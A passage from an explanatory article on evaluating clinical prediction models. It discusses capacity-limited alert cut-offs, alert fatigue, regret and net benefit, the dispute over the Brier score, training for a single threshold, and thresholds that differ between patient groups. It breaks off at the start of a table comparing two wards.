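Alerting the top 10% leaves five places empty. Alerting the top 20% fills the service exactly, but alerting the top 30% is slightly better, even though five people are turned away. This is because the extra alerts bring in people at fairly high risk, who take places from some of those who asked without an alert. Beyond 30%, the additional people have lower risks and start to take places from those who need them more. Alerting the top 30% would still be best if the service could take only ten people, but if it could take 40, it should alert the top 60%.

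Chan and colleagues prove that the best cut-off is the lower of two values, the one that just fills the places and the one that gives the highest average risk among people who ask. If nobody asks without an alert, the rule is to alert just enough people to fill the service, starting with those at highest risk.

They then simulated a sepsis alarm that the NewYork-Presbyterian hospital system was considering, using data from 85,160 patient encounters at eight hospitals. In the simulation, a physician assistant covers 200 patients per shift and has time to check 10 to 100 of them. With cut-offs that always flagged the top 20% or the top 40% of patients, the assistant reached up to 40% fewer sepsis cases in time than with the best cut-off for the available capacity. At low capacity, the shortfall reached 50% even when the assistant favoured patients with high scores.

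The simulation also compared the Epic sepsis model, which had an AUC of 0.826, with a model the researchers trained themselves, which had an AUC of 0.806. When the assistant could check only 10 to 30 patients, using the model with the lower AUC let them reach 13.1% more sepsis cases on average, and 22.8% more at best. That model performed better over the range of cut-offs that a busy assistant would use.

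The exact percentages are uncertain because the request probabilities of 10% and 60% came from consulting a clinician, not from measurement. The researchers also count only true positives, so they treat a needless check as harmless except for the place it takes up. That is reasonable when places are scarce, but their rule always fills the service if it can. In the hospital example, it would use all 400 visits, including the 150 that do more harm than good.

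*Beyond Accuracy* (Ferzana, 2026) compares ways to allocate 50 imaging slots and 30 monitored beds among 500 simulated emergency patients, using the same predictions each time. One policy gives places to patients above a fixed risk cut-off until none are left. A second gives them to the patients with the largest expected benefit, defined as the reduction in risk multiplied by the severity of the condition. The second policy produces 18–25% more total utility, and its advantage grows as places become scarcer. But the simulation scores both policies largely by the quantity that the second one maximizes, so the second was almost certain to do better. The first policy also doesn't rank the patients above the cut-off, so part of the gain may come from ranking alone.

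### Daily limits, delays and a second chance

The hospital example allocates 60 visits as if all 1,000 patients were there at once. On a real ward, patients arrive and leave every day, and unused visit slots can't be carried over to the next day. In *A framework for making predictive models useful in practice*, Jung, Kashyap and colleagues (2020) simulated this for advance care planning at Stanford Hospital. Advance care planning is a conversation in which seriously ill patients say what care they would want if they could no longer speak for themselves. A model predicts which patients will die within 12 months, and doctors offer the conversation to those at high risk.

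A palliative care nurse reviewed patients' charts without seeing the model's predictions. The researchers treated a patient as suitable for the conversation if the nurse would not have been surprised by the patient's death within a year, which was true of 29% of the 178 patients in the analysis. They took the utilities from health costs in the six months after discharge, based mainly on a randomized trial. Care for a suitable patient costs $28,613 with the conversation and $37,085 without it. Care for an unsuitable patient costs $14,970 with it and $11,646 without it. The benefit of a true positive is therefore $8,472 and the harm of a false positive is $3,324, which gives a threshold of 28%. The researchers accept that cost is a stand-in for utility. The purpose of the conversation is to give patients the care they want, and some may want expensive care.

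The simulation covered 5,000 days with an average of 9.4 admissions a day, and compared the benefit with a best case in which every suitable patient the model flags has the conversation.

| Conditions in the simulation | Share of best-case benefit |
|---|---|
| Staff can hold one conversation a day | Just under 50% |
| 30% of conversations are impossible for non-clinical reasons | Just under 75% |
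| A conversation takes two days to complete on average | About 75% |
| A conversation takes four days to complete on average | 62.5% |
| 10% are impossible, staff can hold three a day, and each takes two days | About 66% |
| The same, and an outpatient clinic reaches half of the missed patients | 76% |
| The same, and the clinic reaches all of them | 90.5% |

Delay mattered so much because 57% of stays lasted three days or less, and many patients went home before the conversation was complete. Raising the daily limit soon stopped helping. Five conversations a day gave almost the same result as no limit, because four or more patients rarely needed one on the same day. An outpatient clinic that succeeded half the time was worth more than an extra daily conversation on the ward, whatever the ward's starting capacity.

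The simulation applied the daily limit only to suitable patients, so needless conversations never used up any of the day's places. In a real hospital they would, and a model with many false positives would lose more of its benefit than these figures show.

Timing can also make one model more useful than another with almost the same net benefit. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* (Mišić, Rajaram and Gabel, 2021) criticizes net benefit for ignoring resource limits. The study used records of 19,331 surgical admissions at a University of California, Los Angeles hospital. In 5% of these, the patient was readmitted through the emergency department within 30 days. In the simulation, a clinician sees the eight available patients with the highest predicted risk each working day.

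| Model | Net benefit at 10% | Readmissions foreseen, one day a week | Readmissions foreseen, five days a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOSPITAL, a scoring rule | 0.0049 | 86 | 437 |
| LACE, a scoring rule | 0.0050 | 91 | 456 |
| Regression without laboratory results | 0.0053 | 155 | 502 |
| Regression with laboratory results | 0.0181 | 258 | 672 |

The first three models have nearly the same net benefit, but when the clinician works only one day a week, the regression correctly predicts at least 70% more readmissions than either scoring rule, HOSPITAL or LACE. The scoring rules give a score only on the day of discharge, so a clinician who works on Mondays can choose only among patients who leave on a Monday. The regression gives a score from the end of surgery, so the clinician can choose among everyone still on the ward.

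The gaps between models narrow as capacity grows. The regression with laboratory results correctly predicts three times as many readmissions as HOSPITAL when the clinician works one day a week, but only 54% more when the clinician works five. A clinician who could see every patient would do equally well with any of the models. Extra capacity also brings diminishing returns. If seeing patients prevents 10% of their readmissions, using the best model one day a week saves about $302,000 over the 847-day simulation, after subtracting the clinician's pay. A second day a week raises this to $469,000, and three more days raise it only to $524,000.

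### Alert fatigue

A capacity limit takes effect abruptly, when the team makes the 60th visit and can't make the 61st. Alarms can also wear staff down gradually, until they ignore many or all of the alarms. Hospitals call this alert fatigue or alarm fatigue. A false positive then does more harm than the needless visit, because it makes staff less likely to answer other alerts, some of which are true. This extra harm grows with the number of alerts, so a single harm weight can't represent it.

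If staff answer a share a of alerts, chosen at random, realized net benefit is a times what it would be if they answered every alert. At a threshold of 10%, the hospital's 10% cut-off has a net benefit of 0.061 from 250 alerts per 1,000 patients, and its 20% cut-off has 0.053 from 120. If staff would answer all of the 120 alerts but fewer than 87% of the 250, the hospital should use the higher cut-off, even though its threshold is still 10%. At a response rate of 70%, the lower cut-off has a realized net benefit of only 0.043.

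The best cut-off doubles if each extra alert makes staff just 0.2% less likely to answer each of the others, a change nobody on the ward would notice. At the 20% cut-off, the 120 alerts are together worth about 53 true positives. One more alert, for a patient with a risk just under 20%, would add about 0.11 of a true positive. But it would also lose 0.2% of the 53, which is about 0.11, so there would be no net gain.

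The assumption that staff ignore alerts at random is probably too pessimistic when they know their patients, because a nurse who skips an alert for someone who looks well may often be right. The assumption is too optimistic if staff stop responding to alerts altogether.

*Partial VOROS* (Ratigan, Heuton and colleagues, 2025) addresses alert fatigue by requiring a minimum precision. It cites a survey of critical care doctors in South Korea, whose main worry about early warning systems was too many false positives. The median doctor wanted at least 28.5% of alerts to be correct, which allows at most about 2.5 false alarms for each true one. In the hospital example, the 10% cut-off meets this standard (32% of alerts correct) and the 5% cut-off fails it (23%). In the Yale New Haven data, the Epic index fails it at both 41 points (11%) and 54 points (24%), even with each hospital stay counted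 only once.

Their measure takes the plot of sensitivity against the false positive rate and excludes every point where precision is too low or there are more alerts than staff can handle. For a given cost ratio, a model's score is the area of the remaining region where a classifier would do worse than the model. The final score is the average over a range of cost ratios. With a prevalence of 10%, the doctors' minimum precision requires sensitivity to be at least 3.6 times the false positive rate. A limit of 60 alerts per 1,000 patients would exclude all three of the hospital's original cut-offs.

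A minimum precision is easy to explain to staff, but it rules out an alarm with 28% precision and accepts one with 29%. Precision is also an average across alerts, so a few near-certain cases can make up for many alerts that aren't worth sending. The survey recorded what doctors say they would accept, not how their responses change as alerts multiply.

A response rate alone does not show whether alert fatigue is making staff respond less. The RWJBarnabas team acted in only 37.5% of high-risk stays, but it may have been busy or may have judged that the patient was stable. To test for fatigue, a hospital could set different cut-offs on similar wards and compare how often staff respond to patients above the higher cut-off, who are flagged on all the wards. If staff respond to these patients less often on the wards with more alerts, the difference is the loss to use in the calculation above.

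## When the threshold is not known in advance

Hospitals often have to choose a model before anyone has set a threshold. A vendor sells the same model to hospitals that weigh harm and benefit differently, and researchers who publish a model may never learn who uses it. How much the unknown threshold matters to the choice depends on the models' decision curves.

Sometimes one curve is highest over the whole plausible range of thresholds, as the model's is from 5% to 20% in the hospital example. The hospital can then adopt the model right away, but it needs a more exact threshold before turning on the alarm, because the alarm's cut-off depends on that threshold.

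In other cases the curves cross inside the range. Washton and Toma (2026), in *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, compared three models that identify people who have misused prescription opioids. One had the highest net benefit at thresholds up to 15%, and a second had the highest from 20% to 30%. To choose between them, a clinic only has to decide whether its threshold is above or below the crossing, which is easier than naming an exact figure. In training, a missed case counted three times as much as a false alarm, which implies a threshold of 25%, so the second model is the better choice for anyone who accepts that ratio.

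The hardest case is when people can't agree on a range. For heparin, different methods gave thresholds from 0.3% to 5.4%, and a developer with buyers in many countries may face a wider spread. Many researchers then use a single score that covers all thresholds. Any such score gives some thresholds more weight than others, and looking at regret shows what those weights are.

### Regret and net benefit

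Regret is the expected cost of a model's errors compared with perfect decisions. Flores and colleagues base it on a cost model that Ångström published in 1922 for weather warnings. Taking precautions costs the same whether or not the storm comes, and a storm that catches people unprepared costs more. Let the loss from an untreated case be 1 and the cost of acting be c. Someone with perfect foresight would pay c for each person who needs the action and nothing for anyone else. Compared with that, a false positive wastes c, and a false negative costs 1 instead of c, so it adds 1 − c. With FP and FN as the numbers of false positives and false negatives among n people, regret is

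R(c) = c × FP/n + (1 − c) × FN/n

The harm of a false positive divided by the benefit of a true positive is c/(1 − c), so the threshold is c. The cut-off is again set to c.

Net benefit follows in two steps. Substituting TP/n = π − FN/n, where π is the prevalence, into the formula for net benefit gives

NB(c) = π − FN/n − (FP/n) × c/(1 − c)

The last two terms add up to −R(c)/(1 − c), so

NB(c) = π − R(c)/(1 − c)

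The hospital example confirms this. At a threshold of 10%, regret is 0.1 × 0.170 + 0.9 × 0.020 = 0.035, which gives a net benefit of 0.1 − 0.035/0.9 = 0.061.

| Threshold and cut-off | False positives per 1,000 | False negatives per 1,000 | Regret | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 308 | 8 | 0.023 | 0.076 |
| 10% | 170 | 20 | 0.035 | 0.061 |
| 20% | 60 | 40 | 0.044 | 0.045 |

At any one threshold, π and 1 − c are the same for every model, so the model with the lowest regret has the highest net benefit. The two measures can rank models differently only when someone combines results from several thresholds.

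### The thresholds behind common metrics

Accuracy, the share of people a model classifies correctly, corresponds to a single threshold, c = 1/2. At that threshold both kinds of error have a weight of 1/2, so regret is half the error rate and accuracy equals 1 − 2R(1/2). Accuracy is therefore the right measure for someone who would act only on risks of at least 50%. In the hospital example, accuracy is 90% both with the 20% cut-off and with the alarm off. The most accurate model in Washton and Toma's comparison classified 86.7% of people correctly but missed 61.5% of those who had misused opioids. Since 11.7% of the sample had misused opioids, a model that flagged nobody would have classified about 88% of people correctly.

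The Brier score is an average of squared errors, with the outcome counted as 1 if it occurs and 0 if it doesn't. To see which thresholds it covers, take a person without the outcome whose score is s. This person is a false positive at every threshold up to s and adds c to the total regret at each one. Summed over those thresholds, that comes to s²/2. A person with the outcome is a false negative at every threshold above s and adds (1 − s)²/2. Doubling these amounts gives the two squared errors, so

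Brier score = 2 × the average of R(c) over all c from 0 to 1

Flores and colleagues state the result without the factor of two, although it appears in their proof. The factor doesn't change how models rank. The Brier score's equal weighting of all thresholds matters more, because four fifths of the weight falls on thresholds above 20%, and few hospitals would want to set the threshold for sending a response team that high.

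Log loss, the usual training objective for models that predict probabilities, is the average of −log(s) for people with the outcome and −log(1 − s) for people without it. It also adds up regret, but it weights each threshold c by 1/(c(1 − c)), so a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%. This weighting is even over the log odds of the threshold, so the range from 1% to 10% counts slightly more than the range from 10% to 50%. Log loss therefore suits decisions in which one error is far worse than the other. But a few people with extreme scores can dominate it, and it becomes infinite if even one person with a score of zero has the outcome.

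For the AUC, the weights come from the model. The statistician David Hand showed in 2009 that, if a model is calibrated,

AUC = 1 − (average regret)/(2π(1 − π))

where the average is over thresholds drawn from the model's own scores. In the hospital example, 600 of every 1,000 patients score below 5%, so 60% of the weight is on thresholds below 5% and only 12% is on thresholds above 20%. A second calibrated model with a different spread of scores would have different weights, even in the same hospital. Hand objected that this lets a model determine how much a missed cancer matters compared with a false alarm. The objection applies to reading the AUC as a measure of how good decisions are, not as a measure of discrimination.

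Flores and colleagues also used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to review which metrics researchers used in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences: ICML on machine learning, FAccT on fairness and accountability, and CHIL on health. Accuracy was the most common metric for classifiers at ICML and FAccT, where more than half of the relevant papers used it. At CHIL, the AUC was the most common. Fewer than 15% of papers used the Brier score or log loss. They conclude that most researchers choose metrics that don't match how people will use their models, since most real decisions are independent of each other and have uncertain thresholds. The survey shows which metrics researchers use but not how people use the models, and many conference papers test a training method that nobody intends to deploy.

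### The dispute over the Brier score

The Brier score is attractive because it doesn't require a threshold and is strictly proper. This means, as *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2026) explains, that its expected value is lowest only when the predictions are the true probabilities. A developer therefore can't improve the expected score by exaggerating risks.

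Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, argue that the Brier score is not an adequate guide to clinical decisions. They had seen it used as one in a fertility study, where researchers used the score to select models that they then recommended for choosing drug doses. In a study of Zika infection, a rule that caught 29% of cases with 97% specificity had a much better Brier score than one that caught 81% with 58% specificity.

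The paper's main example is a surgeon deciding whether to remove lymph nodes during a cancer operation. Cancer has spread to the nodes in 20% of patients. Removing them is fairly harmless, but the cancer comes back if diseased nodes are left in place, so a threshold of about 5% is appropriate. Of the two tests, one has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 50%, and the other has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95%. The last column of the table, calculated from these figures, is the average regret over thresholds from 5% to 20%.

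| Test or policy | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 10% | Net benefit at 20% | Average regret, 5% to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive test | 0.41 | 0.169 | 0.146 | 0.090 | 0.059 |
| Specific test | 0.14 | 0.098 | 0.096 | 0.090 | 0.093 |
| Remove nodes from everyone | 0.80 | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0 | 0.100 |
| Remove nodes from no one | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.175 |

The sensitive test is clearly better for this surgeon, but it has a much worse Brier score. The two tests have equal net benefit at a threshold of 20%, with the sensitive test better below that and the specific test better above it. Most of the Brier score's weight is on thresholds above 20%, so the specific test gets the better score.

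The table treats a positive result as a predicted risk of 100% and a negative one as 0%, which exaggerates the gap. When Assel and colleagues instead assigned each patient the actual risk for their test result, the specific test still scored better, with a Brier score of 0.117 against 0.139 for the sensitive test. The comparison between the two default policies is less convincing, because a surgeon who removes nodes from everyone doesn't have to believe that everyone has cancer in them. If both policies assign each patient the average risk of 20%, both have a Brier score of 0.16, so the score can't be used to choose between them.

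Assel and colleagues found a similar problem with miscalibrated models. A model that overestimated risk had a worse Brier score than one that underestimated it (0.171 against 0.154), but a higher net benefit at a 5% threshold (0.158 against 0.148). The problem also occurs when the outcome is common and the threshold is high. At 70% prevalence and an 80% threshold, the more specific of two tests had the higher net benefit but the worse Brier score.

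Assel and Vickers (2025), in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, make the same case against the F1 score, a popular machine learning metric that weights sensitivity and positive predictive value equally. In their cancer example, a more specific test had the highest F1 score, although a missed cancer could be fatal. The same happens with the surgeon's two tests, where the specific test has an F1 score of 0.59 and the sensitive one 0.48. Washton and Toma used F1 to choose the cut-off for one of their models, although they had already stated how much worse a missed case was.

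### Scores for a range of thresholds

Flores and colleagues accept that the ordinary Brier score includes thresholds no clinician would use, which is how they interpret Assel's criticism. But they argue that the fault is in the range, and that the solution is to average regret only over the plausible thresholds, from a to b. This requires no integration. The analyst clips each score s, raising it to a if it is lower and reducing it to b if it is higher. Clipping the outcome y in the same way turns 0 into a and 1 into b. The average regret is then

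[average of (y − clip(s))² − average of (y − clip(y))²]/(2(b − a))

The version that Flores and colleagues print leaves out the 2 in the denominator, so it gives twice the average regret.

Suppose the range is 5% to 20% and a patient who would have stayed well has a predicted risk of 12%. Hospitals with thresholds from 5% to 12% would visit this patient needlessly. The patient's contribution is (0.12² − 0.05²)/(2 × 0.15), or about 0.04. A patient with a predicted risk of 60% counts as if it were 20%, because every hospital in the range would visit. The interval score therefore doesn't reward distinguishing a 30% risk from a 90% risk. Predicting the true probabilities still gives the best expected score, but other predictions can equal it, so the score is proper but not strictly proper.

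This approach gives the right answer for the surgeon's decision. Over the range from 5% to 20%, the sensitive test has the lowest average regret and removing nodes from no one has the highest. Flores and colleagues repeated Assel's comparison with simulated data and found that the interval score ranked the options in almost the same order as net benefit at a 5% threshold. The result for the two tests is solid, since anyone can calculate it from their sensitivity and specificity. The results for the miscalibrated models are less certain because the two papers' figures don't match. At a threshold of 10%, for example, Assel and colleagues found a higher net benefit for the model that overestimated risk than for the one that underestimated it, while Flores and colleagues found the reverse.

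Flores and colleagues' main practical example is tamoxifen, a drug that doctors can prescribe to prevent breast cancer in women at raised risk. An older standard puts the threshold at a risk of 1.66%, the US Preventive Services Task Force recommends 3%, and the literature often cites 2%. Using data from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, they compared two logistic regressions, one of which included breast density, with two versions of XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. One XGBoost version was trained with an internal decision threshold of 2%.

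| Model | AUC | Brier score | Log loss | Interval Brier score, 1.66% to 3% | Interval log loss, 1.66% to 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression without breast density | 0.601 | 0.0263 | 0.156 | 0.000662 | 0.0153 |
| Regression with breast density | 0.606 | 0.0263 | 0.156 | 0.000662 | 0.0153 |
| XGBoost | 0.574 | 0.0263 | 0.155 | 0.000662 | 0.0153 |
| XGBoost trained for 2% | 0.591 | 0.0415 | 0.193 | 0.000545 | 0.0123 |

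The model trained for 2% is by far the worst over all thresholds but the best for the tamoxifen decision, where its Brier-based regret is 18% lower. The ranking holds if the limits of the range move slightly. The other three models are tied, so the reversal is one model moving from last place to first in a single dataset. The comparison doesn't show why that model does better. It may order women better around a 2% risk, or its scores may just be better calibrated there, in which case recalibrating the others could close the gap. An upper envelope decision curve for each model would help distinguish these explanations.

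Choosing a range takes the same judgement as drawing a decision curve. Flores and colleagues prefer it to specifying a full distribution of thresholds, as Hand and others have proposed, because experts can often give plausible limits but struggle to say how thresholds are spread between them. However, an even spread is also a choice, because it depends on the scale. Over a range from 1% to 20%, the interval Brier score, which is even in the threshold itself, puts half its weight on thresholds above 10.5%, while the interval log loss, which is even in the log odds, puts half above 4.8%. If two models' curves cross at 7%, the two scores could rank the models differently.

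### Averaging net benefit itself

It may seem simpler to average net benefit over the range. Talluri and Shete proposed this for curves that cross, using the area under the decision curve between the lowest and highest plausible thresholds. This area is also known as integrated net benefit:

∫ NB(t) dt, from t = a to t = b

Dividing the area under the net benefit curve between thresholds a and b by b − a gives the average net benefit over that range. *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* (2025) points out that using this area assumes either that thresholds are evenly spread among decision makers or that one decision maker cares equally about all of them. In practice, clinicians' thresholds probably cluster towards the middle of the range, and an individual clinician may have only one.

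A deeper objection is that averaging net benefit across thresholds assumes a true positive is worth the same at every threshold, because net benefit is measured in true positives. Millard and colleagues compare this with the Brier curve, which plots 2R(c) against the threshold and has an area equal to the Brier score. The same model always does better on both curves at a given threshold, but the curves rest on different assumptions about costs across thresholds.

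| Threshold | Decision curve: missed case | Decision curve: false positive | Brier curve: missed case | Brier curve: false positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 0.05 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.11 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 20% | 1 | 0.25 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 1 | 9 | 0.2 | 1.8 |

The decision curve fixes the loss from a missed case at 1, while the Brier curve fixes the sum of the losses from a missed case and a needless treatment at 2. Which assumption is more realistic depends on why thresholds differ. Suppose a treatment gives a benefit e to people who need it and imposes a burden h on everyone who receives it. The loss is then e − h for a missed case and h for a needless treatment, and the threshold is h/e. The Brier curve's assumption holds if thresholds differ only because h differs, since the two losses add up to e, which stays constant. The decision curve's assumption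 holds only if e and h rise or fall by the same amount, which keeps e − h constant.

Flores and colleagues argue that the first situation is common. Patients offered prostate cancer treatment may agree about the value of survival but disagree about how bad the side effects are. Across these patients, e is the same but h varies, so it makes sense to average regret but not net benefit.

Millard and colleagues find that neither assumption holds in general. A doctor might use the same cardiovascular risk model to recommend lifestyle advice above a low threshold and advice plus statins above a higher one. Adding statins increases both the burden and the benefit of treatment, so the sum of the two costs is higher for the combined treatment unless statins have no benefit. For osteoporosis, teriparatide is more effective and more expensive than bisphosphonates and has a higher threshold. The decision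 curve's assumption would hold only if the extra cost exactly cancelled out the extra benefit. Millard and colleagues recommend working out the costs for the specific decisions and using them to combine thresholds.

The identity from earlier shows exactly how the two averages differ. Rearranging it gives

R(c) = (1 − c) × (π − NB(c))

The interval score is therefore an average of (1 − c)(π − NB(c)), not of NB(c), although Flores and colleagues at one point call the interval Brier score averaged net benefit. The quantity π − NB(c) is how far the model's net benefit falls below that of perfect prediction, and the factor 1 − c gives high thresholds less weight.

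Averaging net benefit and averaging regret give nearly the same results over a narrow range of low thresholds. If two alarms show no scores, each alarm's true and false positive counts stay the same at every threshold. Averaging net benefit from 5% to 20% then gives a harm weight of 0.146, and averaging regret gives 0.143, so both methods would rank almost any pair of these alarms the same way. From 10% to 90%, the harm weights are 1.75 for net benefit and 1 for regret, and the rankings can differ. For example, an alarm that catches 30 more deteriorations per 1,000 patients than another but raises 25 more false alarms is better by average regret and worse by average net benefit.

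Average net benefit also becomes unstable as the range of thresholds widens, because net benefit has no lower limit. In the hospital example, visiting everyone has a net benefit of −8 at a threshold of 90% and −89 at 99%. A few thresholds that no hospital would use could determine the result of the comparison.

Talluri and Shete deal with the uneven spread of thresholds by weighting the area. If f(t) is the density of thresholds among the people who make the decision, the weighted area is

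∫ NB(t) × f(t) dt

The distribution of thresholds, f, can be estimated from past decisions. If a surgeon removed the seminal vesicles of a patient with a 15% risk of spread, the threshold for that patient was at most 15%. If the surgeon left them in place, the threshold was higher. The method starts with an even distribution and repeatedly adjusts it to fit these decisions. In simulated data, 100 rounds were enough to recover the true distribution. In simulations where one model was modestly better than another, the weighted area detected the difference 53% of the time, compared with 31% for tests at single thresholds.

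The simulated surgeons all knew the predicted risk and acted on it. Real doctors may not, as the heparin prescriptions in Cleveland suggest, and their choices may also reflect a shortage of staff or beds. Even a perfect estimate would describe the thresholds people used in the past, and a hospital may be buying a model to change them.

Weighting thresholds makes more sense when several are in use at once, as when a cardiovascular risk score leads to advice at one level and drugs at another. *The continuous net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues, 2026) extends net benefit to models that inform a continuum of decisions. The weights can then reflect how much each decision matters, which is a more concrete question than how uncertain people are about a single threshold.

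### Training a model for one threshold

If a developer does know the threshold, it seems natural to train the model for that threshold instead of for accurate probabilities everywhere. Gorgels, Barreñada and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Optimizing for the decision not the prediction*. Net benefit is hard to train on because it stays constant until a score crosses the threshold and then jumps. They replaced the jump with a smooth curve, so that a patient just below the threshold counts as partly flagged. They started with a model fitted the usual way, by minimizing log loss, then made the curve steeper in stages as they trained it further.

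The first test of the new method used data from 3,781 people in the Framingham study, of whom 16.7% developed coronary heart disease within 15 years. Models were trained and tested in bands of 2.5 percentage points either side of thresholds of 5%, 10% and 20%. The new method had a slightly lower net benefit than ordinary training in every comparison. For logistic regression at the 20% threshold, the net benefit was 0.0481 with the new method and 0.0515 with ordinary training.

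The study then used 44 public datasets, most with two thresholds each, and excluded the cases where logistic regression performed almost perfectly or had almost no net benefit. The results are averages of standardized net benefit over the remaining 59 combinations of dataset and threshold.

| Type of model | Ordinary training | Training for net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.567 | 0.577 |
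| Generalized additive model, which allows curved relationships | 0.592 | 0.563 |
| XGBoost | 0.675 | 0.672 to 0.674 |

The gain for logistic regression was about 0.01, with a 95% confidence interval that just included zero, and it disappeared with small training sets. Switching to XGBoost without any special training gained about 0.11. The special training helped logistic regression most in the datasets where XGBoost had the largest advantage. This fits the explanation by Gorgels and colleagues that a simple model can't fit the data everywhere, so it benefits from training that focuses on the part that matters, while a flexible model doesn't need that focus.

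Chi and Birbil (2026), in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, trained over a wide range of thresholds instead. Their system produces a scorecard with whole-number points that a person can add up by hand. The points are chosen to maximize average net benefit at ten thresholds from 0% to 90%. On eight public datasets, the scorecard's area under the decision curve did not differ significantly from that of ordinary methods, including logistic regression and XGBoost. The scorecard was better calibrated than XGBoost and used fewer predictors than logistic regression, which may be enough reason to use it. However, the range of thresholds is hard to defend for most medical decisions. The harm weights at the ten thresholds add up to 19.3, and the 90% threshold accounts for 9 of that.

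Chi and Birbil also prove that a large area under the decision curve guarantees a minimum level of discrimination, measured at the same thresholds, and that the converse doesn't hold. A developer who trains for net benefit over a wide range of thresholds therefore can't get a model that ranks patients very badly.

Training for a single threshold carries more risk if the model is later used at a different one. Gorgels and colleagues tested each model only in the band it was trained for, so they did not measure this risk. In the tamoxifen example, the model trained for 2% had the lowest regret of the four near 2% but the highest over the full range. A doctor who used its scores for a more burdensome treatment with a much higher threshold could do worse than with any of the other three.

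A model trained for one threshold can have only slightly lower net benefit at others. Net benefit at 10% depends only on which patients score at least 10%, so a model trained for that threshold might only sort patients into two groups. In the hospital example, such a model would match the original's net benefit at 10%, but would have 0.071 instead of 0.076 at 5%, and 0.038 instead of 0.045 at 20%.

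The lost net benefit can also be very large. Gorgels and colleagues illustrate their method with an invented population in which risk depends on one measurement. The log odds of the outcome rise slowly over the lower half of the measurement's range, as risk goes from 16% to 27%, and steeply over the upper half, as risk climbs to 95%. Logistic regression can fit only one straight line to the log odds. A developer with a threshold of 20% could do best with a line that follows the lower half. At the top of the range, this line gives a score of 42% to people whose true risk is 95%. At a threshold of 50%, the model would flag no one, although 37.5% of the population have a risk above 50%. The lost net benefit is 0.21, equivalent to missing 21 true positives per 100 people.

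Recalibration could fix this model because its scores still rank people correctly, but the user would need local outcome data and a reason to suspect a problem. A developer who doesn't know the buyers' thresholds would be safer training a flexible model to give accurate probabilities over the whole range and letting each hospital set its own cut-off. If the model is calibrated, it is protected against doing worse than the default policies even at thresholds the developer never considered.

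## When the right threshold differs between people or groups

A hospital that sets a threshold usually applies it to every patient, although the harm and benefit of the action vary between patients. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, a guide to testing models on new data, warns that a single threshold is unlikely to suit all settings and individuals. It advises researchers to choose thresholds before the analysis, in discussion with clinical experts and patient focus groups. Those discussions may produce several thresholds, each right for different people.

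### Why thresholds differ

The hospital's threshold of 10% came from a harm of 1 and a benefit of 9. If the visit helps some patients more, with a benefit of 19, their threshold is 5%. If a needless visit harms others more, with a harm of 2.25 and the benefit still 9, their threshold is 20%.

Both reasons apply to statins. *The continuous net benefit* gives the example of people with liver disease, whose doctors may caution them against statins and prescribe them only at a higher cardiovascular risk. Statins are also less effective in some groups, which raises the threshold. Patients with the same prospects can also value those prospects differently, and some, after hearing about possible complications, prefer not to start statins until their risk is much higher.

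A difference in prevalence alone does not justify different thresholds, because it changes neither the harm nor the benefit. If deterioration is more common on one ward than on another, a calibrated model already flags more patients there at the same threshold. Lowering the threshold on that ward would send the team to patients whose risk is below the original threshold, and those visits do more harm than good on average.

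One in four Black men in the UK is diagnosed with prostate cancer during his life, compared with one in eight White men. The government's *Equality impact assessment* (2026) explains that the UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers, still could not recommend screening Black men as a group because it did not know whether their cancers are more aggressive or only more common. If they are only more common, screening would find more cancers that would never have caused harm, and treatment can leave men incontinent or impotent. Finding a cancer would then bring less benefit on average, so the threshold for acting on a man's risk of having any prostate cancer would be higher for this group.

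The committee did recommend screening men aged 45 to 61 who have a harmful BRCA2 variant and a relevant family history, because their cancers are more common and more aggressive. The question of screening Black men is still open. Their mortality from the disease is 30% higher, but past trials included too few of them to give statistically significant results for the group.

Groups can also need different test cut-offs when their probability threshold is the same. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the National Health Service, recommends that doctors consider referring men whose PSA is above a cut-off for their age. PSA rises naturally with age, so the same level can mean a different probability of cancer in a man of 50 and a man of 75. Cut-offs that rise with age could therefore reflect a constant threshold. NICE's *Rationale and impact* cites the natural rise in PSA as a reason for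 age-specific cut-offs, and adds that a lower fixed cut-off would find more cancers but lead to unnecessary biopsies and overtreatment in some age groups. The committee found no strong evidence for either approach and kept the one already in use. Calculating the thresholds implied by NICE's cut-offs would require the probability of cancer at the cut-off for each age.

### Two wards with different thresholds

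Suppose the hospital's 1,000 patients are on two wards of 500 with the same distribution of risk, so each ward has half of every count in the running table. The right threshold is 5% on Ward A and 20% on Ward B.

A hospital that ignores the difference might choose 10% for everyone and read a net benefit of 0.061 from its pooled decision curve. That figure uses a harm weight of 1/9 for every needless visit, which is wrong for both wards. At a cut-off of 10%, each ward has 40 timely visits and 85 needless ones. With the correct harm weights of 1/19 and 1/4, this is equivalent to 40 − 85/19 = 35.5 true positives on Ward A and 40 − 85/4 = 18.8 on Ward B. The total is 54.3 per 1,000 patients, or a net benefit of 0.054. The pooled curve overstates the net benefit because the two correct harm weights average 0.15, well above 1/9 (0.11).

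If each ward uses its own threshold as the cut-off, Ward A has 46 timely and 154 needless visits, and Ward B has 30 of each. Net benefit rises to 0.060. Compared with a shared cut-off of 10%, this is equivalent to reaching six more patients in time per 1,000, with no additional needless visits.

These sums treat a true positive on Ward A as worth the same as one on Ward B. That is correct if a timely visit does the same good on both wards and the thresholds differ because needless visits do more harm on Ward B. But the wards would also have these thresholds if a needless visit did equal harm on both, and the good done by a timely visit was 19 times that harm on Ward A and four times on Ward B. The last column of the table scores the cut-offs on this second assumption, using the harm of one needless visit as the unit.

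| Cut-offs | Ward A, in true positives | Ward B, in true positives | Both wards, in true positives | Both wards, in harms of a needless visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
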